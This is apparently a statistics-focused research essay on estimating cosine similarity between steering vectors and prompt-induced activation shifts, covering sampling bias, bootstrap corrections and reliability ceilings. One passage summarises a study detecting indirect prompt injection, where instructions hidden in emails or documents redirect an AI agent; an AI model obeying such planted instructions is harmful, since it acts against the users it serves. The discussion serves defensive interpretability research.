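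Because every subset came from the 500 reference pairs, its sampling error is also part of the reference. Suppose the subset has m pairs and the reference has N. The reference is then a weighted average of the subset's vector, with weight m/N, and the vector from the remaining pairs. The errors of the remaining pairs are independent of the subset's, so the inner product of the subset's error and the reference's error averages m/N times the squared length of the subset's error. If Σ is the covariance of the pair differences, that squared length averages tr Σ/m, and the inner product averages tr Σ/N. With δ for the length of the true difference,

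expected nested cosine ≈ √((δ² + tr Σ/N)/(δ² + tr Σ/m))

If the behaviour has no effect on the activations, δ is 0 and the cosine is √(m/N). With 150 of 500 pairs, noise alone would give a cosine of about 0.55.

Let R be the reliability of an m-pair vector, meaning the expected cosine between two such vectors from separate sets of pairs. If C is the nested cosine, the formula becomes C² = R + (m/N)(1 − R), which gives

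R = (C² − m/N)/(1 − m/N)

For a nested cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs, R is (0.9025 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.86. Two vectors from separate sets of 150 pairs would be about 31 degrees apart, although 0.95 suggests 18. The table applies the formula to three of Braun's results. (The last one is for a format that adds an instruction to the question.)

| Result | Pure noise would score | Two separate vectors of that size | Two separate 250-pair vectors |
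|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 with 100 pairs | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 with 150 pairs | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 with 10 pairs, instruction format | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.996 |

The error bars, which show the standard deviation over the 25 trials, are too small for the same reason. The trials all draw from one pool of 500 pairs, so their subsets overlap more as they grow. At 500 pairs, the subsets would be identical and the error bars would be zero, whatever the data. At 150 pairs, the scatter of the subset vectors around the reference is about 84% of their full sampling error.

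Each dataset has 1,000 questions, so Braun could have built the reference from 500 pairs that were in none of the subsets. A 150-pair vector that scored 0.95 against the nested reference should score about 0.91 against the separate reference.

### Why some behaviours need more pairs

The last column of the table comes from writing the reliability with n pairs as

R = n/(n + h)

where h = tr Σ/δ² is the number of pairs at which noise makes up half of the vector's squared length. A nested cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to h = 24.

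Braun's data allow a second estimate of h. Braun divided the length of each pair's difference by the length of the steering vector built from all 500 pairs. This ratio would be 1 if every pair differed in the same way. The more the differences vary, the more they cancel in the average, which shortens the vector and raises the ratio. The ratio was about 2 in the datasets where steering worked best and above 4 where it worked worst. Its square is roughly (1 + h)/(1 + h/500), so h is about 3 in the first group and above 15 in the second. A dataset that barely reached 0.95 at 150 pairs should have a ratio of about 4.9, so the two estimates are consistent.

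With 250 pairs, the reliability is therefore about 0.99 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.94 for the least steerable. Each behaviour needs its own ceiling, even when the number of pairs is the same for all of them.

In some datasets the formula is only a rough guide. Braun's appendix lists convergence figures for each dataset and format, presumably averages over small subsets. In the plain format they range from 0.91 to 0.19, the latter with a standard deviation of 0.65. Noise spread over many dimensions could not produce such a large standard deviation. The subset vectors must often have pointed away from the reference, as they would if most of the noise lay along one axis. The answer token is an obvious candidate for the source of this noise, because the matching answer is "A" in some pairs and "B" in others. If the letters are assigned at random, a set of 250 pairs typically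 retains about 6% of the full A-versus-B difference, which can be a lot if the behaviour has a weak effect. Using equal numbers of "A" and "B" pairs would remove most of this noise.

Noise also explains a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where steering improved with more contrastive examples even though the difference between positive and negative activations became smaller. A vector from n pairs has an average squared length of δ²(1 + h/n), so it should get shorter as n grows. With h = 24, a vector from ten pairs is about 1.8 times as long as the true difference, and one from 250 pairs is about 1.05 times as long. The extra length is noise, and on average both vectors have the same component along the true direction. The paper instead concludes that stability matters more than the size of the vector.

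This would also explain why, for a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength increased. At a given strength, the small-sample vector adds just as much of the intended direction but more random disturbance, so the text should deteriorate sooner. (This assumes that the vectors were not rescaled to a common length.)

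### Seven prompt formats

Braun also built vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The plain format appends the answer letter to the question. Other formats add an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, and each of these comes with and without the appended answer. Without an appended answer, Braun recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. (The version with only an instruction gives a prompt-induced shift, with the opposite instruction as its baseline.)

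Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, report cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors from different formats, each computed from 250 pairs. The cosines were 0.32 to 0.44 among the three formats without an appended answer and 0.25 to 0.86 among the four with one, where the three that add an instruction or examples were the most alike (0.61 to 0.86). The lowest cosines, down to 0.07, were between a format with an appended answer and one without. One reason the researchers suggest is that choosing an answer letter and continuing after it are different tasks for the model.

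Sampling noise explains very little of this. If two formats had the same true direction, a cosine of 0.61 would require a reliability of 0.61 at 250 pairs. The convergence curve would then have reached only about 0.80 at 150 pairs, well below the value for most datasets. The lower cosines would require even more noise.

The highest cosine, 0.86, is closer to the ceiling. Suppose both formats have a reliability of 0.91, as in a dataset that only just reached 0.95. The true cosine would be 0.86/0.91, or about 0.94, if their errors were independent, and about 0.85 if their errors were completely shared. The errors are probably related, because the formats use the same questions. In either case, even these two formats' directions seem to be 20 to 30 degrees apart. Noise could matter more in the few datasets that converged slowly, but checking this would require a separate cosine for each dataset.

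Braun and colleagues did not report how much vectors of the same format vary. They write that this variation hides the differences between formats with 5 to 30 pairs and disappears with 200 to 500 pairs, where cosines are above 0.99. For the plain format, cosines this high are probably a result of overlap between the sets. Two random sets of 250 from the same 500 pairs share about half their pairs, and sets of 500 would be identical. Sets of 250 with no pairs in common would reach 0.99 only if h were at most 2.5, which is lower than the estimate for even the most steerable behaviours.

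The instruction format converged fastest, but this doesn't make it a better measure of the behaviour. Every pair in a dataset uses the same two instructions, one encouraging the behaviour and one discouraging it. The high reliability therefore applies to new questions but not to new wordings of the instructions, as with the cost instructions in the clinical study.

The seven formats steered about equally well on average, and for many pairs of formats, the effects correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Agreement across individual questions was much weaker, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The test questions always used the plain format without an answer, which may have favoured the vectors built from that format.

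### How to bootstrap a cosine

Braun and colleagues give no intervals for the between-format cosines. A bootstrap can supply them by using the existing pairs to imitate repeats of the study with new questions. For the cosine between two vectors built from 250 pairs each, the standard procedure is:

1. Draw 250 pairs with replacement from the first vector's 250 pairs. Some come up several times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
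2. Average their differences to get a new version of the first vector.
3. Do the same for the second vector and compute the cosine between the two new vectors.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and keep the central 95% of the cosines.

The procedure treats the sample as if it were the population. This works for a mean, but it biases a cosine. The original vector is **d** + **e**, the true difference plus its sampling error. Resampling varies around that vector, so the new vector is **d** + **e** + **e**\*, where **e**\* is a second error of about the same size. The squared length of the noise therefore doubles on average. If the two vectors have independent errors and reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the bootstrap values centre near

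observed cosine/√((2 − R₁)(2 − R₂))

Suppose two vectors have the same true direction and each has a reliability of 0.86. The expected cosine between them is 0.86, but the bootstrap values centre near 0.76, which is even further from the true cosine of 1. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the bootstrap interval can be narrow enough to exclude both the true cosine and the observed one.

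Comparing the mean of the bootstrap values with the original estimate shows whether the bootstrap is biased. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) makes this comparison for a statistic computed from distances between distributions. The bootstrap means were 1.5907 and 1.5914, slightly above the original estimates of 1.5875 and 1.5888, presumably because noise makes distances larger.

### Two resamples of the same data

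It is tempting to use the cosine between two bootstrap resamples of one dataset as its reliability. But both resamples contain the original error **e**. Their expected inner product is δ² plus one share of noise, and each has an expected squared length of δ² plus two shares, so

expected cosine between two resamples ≈ 1/(2 − R)

With pure noise, this is 0.5, whereas the expected cosine between two separate halves is zero. The table below compares five measures of agreement. Its last column assumes a cosine of 0.86 between separate samples of 150 pairs.

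| Vectors compared | Pure noise | Reliability of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate samples | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two random subsets of 150 from the same 500 pairs | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| A subset of 150 and all 500 pairs | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Two bootstrap resamples of one sample | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| A bootstrap resample and the original sample | 0.71 | 0.94 |

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) reports cosines between resamples. The paper studies attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Its detector measures how much each of the model's attention heads attends to the user's instruction rather than to the data. It weights each head by the difference between the head's average scores for attacks and for harmless inputs, divided by the variance of those scores, so the weights form a rescaled difference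 vector.

To find out whether different datasets produce the same weights, Kawasaki and Lee drew 200 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and refitted the weights for Qwen2-1.5B. Weights from resamples of the same dataset had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 for three of the datasets, but only 0.80 for AgentDojo, a small set of realistic agent tasks, and 0.77 for InjecAgent, which has 992 attacks but only 16 harmless examples. The cosines between AgentDojo and the other datasets were 0.06 to 0.17. They treat the within-dataset values as an upper bound on the cosine between datasets, and conclude that the AgentDojo weights favour different heads rather than being a noisier version of the same weights.

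The bound is looser than it looks. If two resamples of one dataset have an average cosine of B, the share of a resampled vector's squared length that is signal is 2B − 1. The expected cosine between resamples of two datasets with the same true direction is then √((2B₁ − 1)(2B₂ − 1)). For AgentDojo and InjecAgent this is about 0.57, well below 0.77. (The formula is approximate here because the weights also depend on estimated variances.)

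The conclusion about AgentDojo still holds after this correction. If the directions were identical, the cosines between AgentDojo and the other four datasets would be 0.57 to 0.77, but the upper ends of the reported intervals are only 0.27 to 0.46. The cosine of 0.80 between AgentDojo's own resamples has to be compared with 0.5 rather than zero, because weights that were pure noise would give about 0.5 between resamples and near zero with every other dataset. A value of 0.80 implies a reliability of about 0.75. The weights also gave an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out AgentDojo tasks, which pure noise would not.

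Kawasaki and Lee have weaker support for another conclusion, that the cosine of 0.53 between InjecAgent and deepset, a set of simple text attacks, is within resampling noise. They compare it with the cosines between InjecAgent's own resamples, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.94. But pure noise gives a cosine of about 0.5, so being inside that range shows little. Identical directions would give about 0.72, which is above the upper end of the interval for the two datasets, 0.66. The two directions may well differ, though the estimate of 0.72 is uncertain because there are so few harmless examples.

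### Splitting before resampling

Researchers can avoid the bias by splitting the pairs into two halves before resampling within each half. If they resample first, copies of the same pair can end up in both halves, and the vectors computed from the two halves would have a cosine of about a third even if the data were pure noise.

They can then bootstrap the corrected cosine with the cross-half formula from the quantization case, which uses only inner products between different halves. The errors that resampling adds to the two halves are independent, so they average out of every inner product, and the bootstrap values centre near the corrected cosine of the original data. The interval is somewhat too wide when noise dominates, because resampling triples the variance that comes from multiplying one error by another. Averaging over many random splits makes the result depend less on any one split.

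Dividing each bootstrap cosine by a ceiling computed from the original data corrects for only one of the two errors in each vector. Subtracting the expected noise from the squared lengths in each resample also removes only one of them.

The jackknife is a simpler alternative. The researcher leaves out one pair at a time and recomputes the cosine, which gives n values θ₁ to θₙ. Removing one pair of 150 adds hardly any noise, so these values stay close to the observed cosine. They also vary much less than cosines from new samples would, so the standard error has to scale them up:

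standard error = √(((n − 1)/n) Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²)

where θ̄ is their mean. If the two vectors come from separate datasets, the researcher does this for each dataset and adds the squared standard errors.

The jackknife also estimates the bias as (n − 1)(θ̄ − θ), where θ is the observed cosine and θ̄ is the mean of the leave-one-out cosines. With two datasets, the two biases add. In the example with a true cosine of 1 and an observed cosine of 0.86, subtracting the estimated bias gives about 0.98. This correction works less well at low reliability, where the bias is no longer roughly proportional to 1/n.

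### Choosing what to resample

All these methods assume that the resampled items are independent, which is why Gangloff resamples whole mathematical structures. Pairs that share a structure depend on the same texts and would be present or absent together in another collection of concepts. Drawing the pairs one by one makes the resamples too similar and the intervals too narrow.

Prompts from one template cause the same problem. Suppose 250 prompts come from ten templates with 25 prompts each, and a fifth of the error variance is common to all the prompts from a template. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times what it would be with independent prompts, so the 250 prompts estimate the mean about as precisely as 43 independent ones. The researcher should resample whole templates, and keep all the prompts from a template in the same half when splitting the data.

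Even this is unreliable with few groups. In Kuli's comparison between different speakers, happiness was only 0.01 closer to itself than to surprise, while the margin for sadness was 0.58. Ten speakers can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and computing the margin for every split would show how much the 0.01 depends on how the speakers are divided.

Resampling should also keep the two members of a prompt pair together, so that what they share still cancels. If their activations correlate at 0.9, resampling the positive and negative prompts separately makes the variance of the difference ten times too large. For unpaired data, the researcher can keep the class sizes fixed by resampling within each class, as Kawasaki and Lee did.

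When two vectors come from the same questions, as in Braun's formats, each resample should use the same questions for both. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) similarly compares vision models trained on coarse categories with models trained on 1,000 classes by recomputing both scores on the same resampled images and taking the difference, which removes variation that affects both scores equally.

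Braun's 36 datasets cover fewer than 36 independent behaviours, because five are about self-awareness and three are about coordinating with other AIs or other copies of the model. If an average over the datasets is meant to apply to other behaviours, the bootstrap should resample each such family as a whole.

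## Prompting compared with steering vectors, from raw cosine to corrected estimate

Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering methods to imitate prompts and found that two methods can both reproduce a prompt's effect on a model's activations while adding vectors that have a low cosine with each other. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that prompting and steering work differently. A high cosine can also mislead, because it can come from something that all instructions share.

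### Training steering methods to imitate a prompt

For each trait, such as sycophancy, Heyman and Vandeputte used 20 training questions and five instructions that elicit the trait. The model answered each question ten times under each instruction, giving 1,000 responses. They dropped responses that were incoherent or did not show the trait. They then trained the steering methods to reproduce the shifts that the prompts caused at each token of the remaining responses.

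Single-layer methods add a vector at one layer (layer 16 in Llama-3.2-3B), and all-layer methods learn a separate vector for every layer. Constant methods add the same amount at every token. Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) methods let the amount depend on the token's activation **a**, by adding

α · max(0, **w**·**a** + b) · **z**

where **z** is the steering vector, **w** and b are learned, and α sets the overall strength.

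The table shows average scores for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). Each method's strength is set so that its text is as coherent as prompted text. The first row is the usual difference in means, and the other four methods were trained to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
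| Constant, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Heyman and Vandeputte measure how closely a method matches the prompt by dividing the length of the mismatch by the length of the prompt-induced shift. This relative error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no steering. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer PSR method matched best, and the all-layer constant method also had a low error. The single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they add the vector, but below 1 in later layers.

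From layer 10 onwards, the all-layer PSR method was closer to the prompted activations than an equivalent instruction for the same trait was. Averaging could explain this result, which Heyman and Vandeputte call surprising. Suppose each instruction's shift is the sum of a part shared by all five instructions and an individual part, and that the individual parts are orthogonal and equally long. Two instructions' shifts are then about 1.41 times that length apart, while each shift is only about 0.89 times that length from the average of all five. A method that learned only the average would therefore have about 0.63 times the error of an equivalent instruction.

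A relative error ε below 1 also guarantees a cosine of at least √(1 − ε²) between the two shifts, so an error of 0.6 means a cosine of at least 0.8. An error above 1 doesn't constrain the direction. Even a vector that points exactly the right way has an error above 1 if it is more than twice as long as it should be. Constant steering can easily overshoot like this at tokens that the prompt barely affects.

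### Why dissimilar vectors can match the same prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte also plot the cosines between the learned vectors **z** for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. Vectors from the all-layer methods have low cosines with each other, even at layers where both methods match the prompt well. The single-layer vectors are more similar to each other but nearly orthogonal to the all-layer ones. The difference-in-means vector is closest to the PSR vectors trained to match activations.

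All-layer methods can add different vectors at each layer because only the running total has to match. Suppose a prompt has shifted the activation by (1, 1) after two layers. One method could add (1, 0) at the first layer and (0, 1) at the second, and another could add them in the opposite order. If the layers pass the shifts on unchanged, the totals are equal although the two methods' vectors are orthogonal at both layers. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the low cosines to such trade-offs, which are possible when all the layers are trained together.

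The single-layer and all-layer vectors also estimate different things. A single-layer vector has to reproduce the prompt's cumulative effect up to that layer, whereas an all-layer vector adds only one layer's contribution. A cosine near zero between them is therefore not evidence that prompting and steering differ. To study one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing the prompt's effect at that layer only and leaving it in place at the others.

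Even a single-layer vector need not point along the prompt-induced shift at its own layer, because it is trained to reduce the mismatch at that layer and all later ones, where the shifts are longer. If it were trained on the mismatch at its own layer alone, the best constant vector would be an average of the prompt-induced shifts.

Later layers also change the direction of a shift. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift from an early vector became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. Yet by the final layer, the average shifts from all the vectors except the last layer's had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal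 to the originals. Neither worked as well, so orthogonal vectors are not necessarily interchangeable.

Zhu and Zhu show that steering can also imitate a prompt through attention. An extra prompt token gives later tokens one more token to attend to. For a single attention head and a single later token, they prove that shifting an existing token can have exactly the same effect. This requires a direction that changes how much attention the token receives without changing the information it passes on. The shift they construct depends on the head's weights, so it may be very different from the shift the prompt causes. The same shift is exact for only some of the other later tokens, and a longer prompt can reduce their number.

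Vectors can differ even more if only the output has to match. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions orthogonal to their steering vectors, and trait scores changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. At the steered layer, such an addition would count as a mismatch with the prompted activations.

### Reference points for the published cosines

Heyman and Vandeputte give two reference points for the relative error, one for no steering and one for equivalent instructions. They give no null baseline, reliability ceiling or interval for the cosines.

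A suitable null distribution would use vectors for other traits from the same method and layer, and it could be wide. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed 377 to 463 role vectors per model and subtracted their mean. Between 4 and 19 principal components explained 70% of the remaining variance, depending on the model. The effective dimension of these role vectors is therefore at most about 8 in the model with 4 components and 39 in the model with 19. The standard deviation of cosines between unrelated roles is then at least about 0.35 in the first model and 0.16 in the second.

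Estimating a ceiling would require learning each method's vectors twice, from different questions and with different random seeds. This matters most for the all-layer methods. If many sets of vectors give the same total, two runs of one method might find different sets. Their cosine could then be as low as the cosine between two methods, and more data would not raise it.

A confidence interval should come from resampling the 20 questions rather than the 1,000 responses. Five instructions are too few to estimate precisely how much the vectors depend on wording.

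Even with these reference points, the cosine compares a steering vector only with the average effect of a prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, fitted functions that turn a model's activations under one prompt into those under another. In six models, adding a constant vector explained more of the change than any other component. But adding a constant vector leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, while prompts change them. For example, when the question is about emotion instead of topic, the model groups stories by emotion. They needed an affine function, which can also rotate, stretch and mix dimensions, to reproduce most of this regrouping. A steering vector would miss the regrouping even if its cosine with the average prompt-induced shift were 1.

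### What any instruction adds

Part of a prompt-induced shift may be common to all instructions. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 20 system prompts in 17 models, including four minimal prompts that ask for almost nothing. Safety prompts noticeably changed the activations in 7.3% of layers and minimal prompts in 4.9%, not a significant difference. Persona prompts changed 50.3%. The profile across layers for a prompt that removed all restrictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the profile for the safety prompts.

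Minimal prompts are a good control, but these results cannot show whether the shifts point in the same direction. Usama and Chang measured similarity with CKA, which subtracts the mean over tokens, so a prompt that adds the same vector to every token does not change the score. The layer profile records only how much each layer changes, so two prompts could shift the activations in opposite directions and still have identical profiles.

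Fine-tuning gives a clearer example of a shared direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured how training on each of 24 traits shifted the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base on neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines between the shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84. One shared direction accounted for about 52% of each shift's length, so two shifts with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.27 (0.52²).

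*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared two activation shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, one from fine-tuning and one from adding eight turns of generic dialogue before the question. Their cosine was 0.64 at layer 12 and 0.72 at layer 14. Both vectors raised the rate at which the model gave in to misleading cues from 0.18 to between 0.53 and 0.88. A control vector, the fine-tuning shift on prompts that were not multiple-choice questions, had similar cosines with the original fine-tuning shift (0.70 and 0.68) but raised the rate only to 0.28.

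### A constructed comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether an instruction to be sycophantic and a sycophancy steering vector move activations in the same direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Both true vectors have length 1 and share an "any instruction" part of length 0.5. The steering vector could contain this shared part if its sycophantic responses came from prompts with an instruction and its neutral ones did not. The remaining parts of the two vectors are orthogonal to the shared part and have a cosine of 0.4 with each other. The shared part contributes 0.25 to the cosine and the rest contributes 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, so the true cosine is 0.55.

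The researcher has only noisy estimates, and could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the layer, the token position and the claim before computing any cosine. Li and Ni recommend also deciding in advance which conditions to average over and which to report separately. If the claim is about sycophancy instructions in general, the researcher should average over several wordings. If it is about one particular system prompt, one wording is enough.
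2. Measure the reliability of each vector. Split-half cosines of 0.43 for the prompt-induced shift and 0.82 for the steering vector give full-sample reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.90 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The reliability ceiling is √(0.60 × 0.90), or 0.73.
3. Compute the raw cosine and compare it with a null. The expected value is 0.40, which is 26 standard deviations above the isotropic null. This rules out two independent, uniformly random directions and little else. If the effective dimension were 40, the same cosine would be only 2.6 standard deviations above zero.
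4. Repeat the comparison with unrelated instructions of the same length and format. These share only the common part with the steering vector, so their expected cosine is 0.18 at the same reliability. If the sycophancy instruction scores higher than all of 19 unrelated ones (p = 0.05), it has something more in common with the steering vector than instructions in general do.
5. Compare the raw cosine with the ceiling. A value of 0.40 is well below 0.73, so if the interval confirms the gap, the vectors are not the same direction. Dividing by the ceiling gives a corrected cosine of 0.55, an angle of 57 degrees. This measures the whole overlap, including the common part.
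6. Remove the common part from both vectors and measure the reliabilities again. They fall to 0.53 and 0.87 because the signal is smaller but the noise is not. The ceiling is now 0.68 and the raw cosine 0.27.
7. Divide 0.27 by 0.68. The result is 0.40, the cosine between the parts that are not common to all instructions, or an angle of 66 degrees.
8. Compute an interval by splitting the data first and then resampling within each half, repeating steps 6 and 7 for every resample.

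The researcher can conclude that the instruction and the steering vector move activations in partly the same direction, and that almost half of their overlap (0.25 of 0.55) would occur with any instruction. The sycophancy study found that cosine and effect on behaviour are not simply proportional, so the remaining cosine of 0.40 does not mean that the instruction has 40% of the steering vector's effect.

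The order of steps 6 and 7 matters. Dividing 0.27 by the old ceiling of 0.73 would give 0.37, which is too low. Subtracting the unrelated instructions' raw cosine from the original raw cosine would give 0.22, which is not an estimate of the specific overlap.

The researcher also has to estimate the common part. One way is to average the shifts from many unrelated instructions and remove the average's direction from both vectors. An average over 20 instructions still contains some noise and some of what is specific to each instruction, so removing its direction would leave about a fifth of the common part's squared length, and the final estimate would be about 0.44 instead of 0.40. With 100 instructions, the estimate would be 0.41.

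This average is a misleading benchmark for the raw cosine. It has almost no noise, so its expected raw cosine with the steering vector is about 0.47, higher than the 0.40 for the sycophancy instruction. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes a similar problem in predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. When the control cells are a biased baseline, predicting the average response for every change scores well even though the prediction is the same for each one.

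### Fewer prompts and a shared baseline

With fewer prompts, the expected corrected cosine is still 0.40, but its uncertainty grows. The table shows the constructed example with less data. The standard errors are approximate and are calculated as if the reliabilities were known.

| Prompts | Raw cosine | Raw cosine without common part | Ceiling without common part | Standard error of corrected cosine, 4,096 equal dimensions | Standard error, 40 equal dimensions | Corrected cosine with shared baseline |
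|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| A quarter | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| A tenth | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.14 |

If the noise is spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a tenth of the prompts is enough to show that the specific parts are related but different. If the noise is spread over only 40 dimensions, a quarter of the prompts gives an interval of about 0.40 ± 0.8. That interval includes both 0 and 1, so the specific parts could be unrelated or identical.

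Even with all the prompts, the result would be hard to interpret in 40 dimensions. The interval is about 0.08 to 0.72, so sampling error alone probably does not explain the overlap. But two unrelated directions in 40 dimensions often have a cosine as large as the raw value of 0.27 by chance, since it is only 1.7 standard deviations above zero under the null.

The last column assumes that the researcher subtracted activations on the same neutral prompts to get both vectors, and that these prompts account for half of the steering vector's squared error. This shared error raises the inner product, and the correction magnifies the increase. In this column, using fewer prompts makes the two vectors look more alike, and with a tenth as many the corrected cosine is above 1. Someone who saw only the 0.70 in the middle row might conclude that prompting and steering mostly coincide. The expected value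 would return to 0.40 if the researcher used separate neutral prompts for each vector, or used only inner products between different halves of the data.

### What to report beside a cosine

A reader can interpret a cosine between a prompt-induced shift and a steering vector if the researcher also reports:

- the layer and token position of both vectors, and any rescaling of the coordinates. In Gemma-3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues found cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 among three vectors for the same cue, but a fourth, from layer 3, aligned with none of them.
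- the number of prompts, and how many independent questions, templates and wordings they come from.
- the spread of the null baseline and the effective dimension behind it.
- the cosines for unrelated instructions or concepts from the same recipe.
- the reliability of each vector, and whether the two halves differ in questions, wordings or both. The average cosine between single pairs and the steering vector, which Braun uses to measure agreement, is not a substitute because it does not rise with more data. It can be 0.2 for a vector whose reliability is 0.91.
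- any prompts or baseline samples that the two vectors share.
- the method of removing the common part, with the raw cosine and the ceiling before and after.
- the corrected cosine with its interval, and a margin fixed in advance if the claim is that the directions are the same.
- the effect of each vector on behaviour, at strengths that disturb the model equally.

Two sentences could report the main result of the constructed comparison with noise spread evenly over all dimensions: "The raw cosine was 0.40, against a ceiling of 0.73 and an average of 0.18 for unrelated instructions. After we removed the component common to all instructions, the corrected cosine was 0.40 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.43)."
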